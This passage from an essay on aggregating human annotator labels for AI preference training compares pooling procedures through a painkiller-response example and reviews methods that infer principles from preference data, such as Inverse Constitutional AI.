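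They also point out that annotators usually judge whether a response is good in a particular respect, such as harmlessness. In their view, such labels help a model learn a standard and should not be maximised themselves, so developers should choose the pooling rule that best serves that standard. This undercuts the usual argument from Harsanyi's theorem, which starts by requiring AI systems to follow every unanimous human preference. A unanimous label may be strong evidence about what is harmful, but it can still be misleading.

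Mongin reached a similar conclusion by arguing that a bare preference gives an observer no reason to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further. They think preferences come from values and reasons that people can't always compare on a single scale. Even a perfect record of everyone's preferences would leave some of those values out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people whom an AI system affects should negotiate the standards for its role. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank all possible consequences. People with different values can accept the same standards, as drivers with different destinations accept the same traffic rules. If no agreement exists, developers could sometimes use standards that people would hypothetically accept, or build separate systems for different users.

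The proposal still relies on agreement between people whose reasons differ, but they now have to agree on the standards rather than on verdicts about single responses. It favours pooling by criteria, because people who have accepted "accurate, safe and relevant" as the test have some reason to accept its results. But they would also need to agree on the combination rule and the voting thresholds. If their agreement is only hypothetical, a further weakness is that the developers have to decide what people would accept.

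### One response under seven procedures

The painkiller response shows how much the choice of procedure matters. It must be accurate, safe and relevant to pass. Annotator 1 finds it irrelevant, Annotator 2 inaccurate and Annotator 3 unsafe, and each accepts it on the other two criteria.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool overall labels | One verdict per annotator | The pooled label matches any unanimous verdict | The reasons for the verdict | Fail |
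| Majority vote on each criterion | Per-criterion labels and a combination rule | The verdict follows from the pooled criteria | Some unanimous verdicts | Pass |
| Supermajority on each criterion | The same, with every criterion necessary | Both of the above, if the threshold is high enough | Many good responses that draw scattered objections | Fail |
| Count unanimity only where reasons agree | The annotators' reasons and a fallback rule | Conflicting reasons never bind the developers | A verdict when reasons conflict, unless the fallback gives one | Pass, if the fallback is a majority vote on each criterion |
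| Collect both labels and review conflicts | Both kinds of label from the same people, and a reviewer | A person examines every conflict | Time, and the annotators' final say | Sent to review |
| Discuss before labelling | Time and a way to talk | Annotators can correct each other | Independent judgments | Depends on the discussion |
| Infer reasons from preferences | Many comparisons and a language model | Readable hypotheses without new labels | Knowledge of the annotators' actual reasons | Fail, for uncertain reasons |

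The third row uses the earlier threshold of more than two thirds, and the response falls just short of it on every criterion. The fourth procedure follows Mongin's proposal to disregard unanimity that rests on conflicting reasons. Gilboa and colleagues' restricted Pareto condition does something similar for forecasts. Developers who use the fourth procedure need a way to tell whether reasons conflict or merely differ.

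The guarantees in the table do not cover fitting a reward model to the pooled labels. A linear reward can still rank two responses against everyone's preference because of how it fits other pairs.

### Review and discussion

Review suits the painkiller case because one of the disputes is about a fact. A pharmacist can check the dose and fail the response if the dose is wrong. If the dose is right, the reviewer still has to decide whether the response should have sent the user to a pharmacist and whether the long account of pharmacology matters. On those questions, the reviewer's opinion replaces the annotators'. That is acceptable if the annotators' role is to apply the developers' judgment, but not if the annotators have the authority to decide for themselves.

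The size of the downside depends on what counts as a conflict. The next table extends the earlier calculation for three annotators who each have an independent 90% chance of passing each necessary criterion.

| | Three criteria | Ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Majorities on the criteria pass a response that every annotator fails | 0.3% | 13% |
| Majorities on the criteria pass a response that most or all annotators fail | 10% | 47% |

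With ten criteria, a developer who reviewed every mismatch with the majority would examine almost half the responses. Reviewing only overridden unanimous verdicts would still mean examining about one in eight. Real annotators' objections probably overlap more than in this calculation, which would mean fewer reviews, but long rubrics with strict combination rules still need many reviewers or some way to prioritise.

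Annotators can also help by reporting when they can't decide. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that a learning algorithm needed considerably fewer questions to learn a person's preferences accurately if the person could report indecision. The simulated people reported their indecision reliably, so the gain with real annotators may be smaller. A unanimous label from annotators who all say they were torn would be a good candidate for review.

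Discussion can resolve a conflict or only change the vote count. If Annotator 2 shows the others an official leaflet that contradicts the dose, all three will mark the response as inaccurate, and both orders of pooling will fail it. If Annotator 2 instead misread the unit and withdraws the objection, Annotator 2 will pass the response, while the other two will still fail it for different reasons. The vote to fail is then two to one instead of unanimous, but a majority still accepts each criterion, so the overall vote still conflicts with the criterion votes.

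Nehring's arguments about investors and trustees apply most directly after such a discussion. Before it, a verdict may be unanimous only because people have not yet heard what the others know.

The main danger of discussion is that annotators adopt a confident colleague's mistake. Who takes part also matters. Coyne describes a Slack channel where Anthropic's researchers and annotators discussed hard cases, and thinks it diluted the annotators' independent evidence with the researchers' own judgments, though it may have been necessary in practice. Developers could ask annotators to label each response alone, discuss the conflicts without the developers, and then label again. Keeping both sets of labels would show whether the annotators changed their minds about a criterion or only about the verdict.

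### Inferring reasons from preferences

Many existing datasets contain only overall preferences, and the people who gave them are no longer available to explain. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover principles from such data. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

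1. A language model sees pairs of responses with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and records which response it favours, if it applies.
4. The software discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to predict the labels, and the best of the rest form the constitution.

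In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a dataset of human preferences, so that the model's usual judgments would mostly be wrong. The model matched 61% of unseen reversed labels with an inferred constitution and 34% without one, so the constitution's principles captured something about the labels.

This doesn't show that annotators used those principles. Findeis and colleagues stress that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. If all three annotators preferred a short referral over the painkiller response, a model could propose "choose the shorter response", "choose the response with no wrong dose" or "choose the response that mentions a pharmacist". Each principle fits the label, but none shows that the annotators disagreed.

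The reversed labels also came from a majority vote among four annotators, which removed any conflict between their reasons before the method began. A separate constitution for each annotator would be more useful for finding spurious agreement. Findeis and colleagues inferred such constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each constitution helped predict its own user's choices but didn't transfer well to the other user's. However, the users had given only 9 and 12 labels, which left none for a proper test.

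With more labels, this approach could help in the sibling example. The two annotators labelled the letter identically, but on other prompts one might regularly favour distance from relatives and the other reconciliation. Developers could then ask both annotators about the letter.

*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a wider range of reasons. Language models play different personas and debate each comparison, and the method derives its principles from their competing rationales. On two benchmarks of creative preferences, it predicted choices better on average than earlier methods based on principles or on prompting a model to deliberate. A debate could alert developers to conflicts that a single explanation would miss. But the personas are not the annotators, so "democratic" describes the debate and doesn't mean that the people who gave the labels had a say.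 A principle may also improve predictions without being anyone's reason for a choice.

Another approach adds people's general expectations of AI to their choices between particular responses. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked participants to compare a constitution built this way with one from the original inverse method. Of the 102 answers, 70 mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the new constitution. One participant found the original more focused on style. Comparisons may reveal little about people's ethics when the two responses differ mainly in style. The result supports asking people directly what matters to them, although it shows which constitution they liked, not whether it explained their labels.

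Even an accurate list of principles lacks a rule for combining them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) combined the same principles in two ways, by letting a language model weigh them and by taking a simple majority vote among them. The two methods chose the same response in only 73% of comparisons. Improving the principles raised agreement to 78% and brought the majority vote's accuracy (64.6%) close to the language model's (65.5%).

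Models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model judged twice. An inferred principle therefore can't replace a person's per-criterion label.

More modestly, Clifford and colleagues suggest that developers can send a comparison to a person when its predicted preference changes with the combination rule or the model. This would help prioritize review in datasets too large to relabel. It wouldn't catch every spurious agreement, because a constitution can predict a unanimous label under every combination rule and model and still give the wrong reason for it.

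### Matching the procedure to the decision

Pooling overall labels is the natural choice when the question is what annotators themselves want, or what their community finds acceptable overall. Conflicting reasons are then worth recording, but they don't give developers grounds to overrule a unanimous overall judgment.

For questions of fact, developers have more reason to pool by criterion, as long as the criteria are fairly independent and cover everything important. The level of support required should depend on how reliable the annotators are and which mistake is worse. If passing a dangerous response is much worse than rejecting a good one, requiring a supermajority makes sense even apart from its effect on unanimity. A unanimous "fail" that contradicts the criteria is still a useful warning that the rubric may be incomplete.

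If annotators have authority, developers should agree on the procedure with them before anyone labels a response. If developers chose between the overall verdict and the criteria afterwards, they could pick whichever result they preferred and still credit the annotators with the decision. Coyne warns that this kind of mismatch can make responsibility for harm seem to pass to annotators when developers have kept it.

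All seven procedures judge one response or comparison at a time, but some values can't be assessed that way. Flanigan and Si's example is someone who wants a decision rule to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately, where whether one decision fits that aim depends on the others. Likewise, every annotator might accept each of a hundred responses that criticise a politician, yet object to a model that criticises politicians from only one party. Their unanimous approval of the responses wouldn't mean they approve of the model, so developers would have to ask about the pattern directly.
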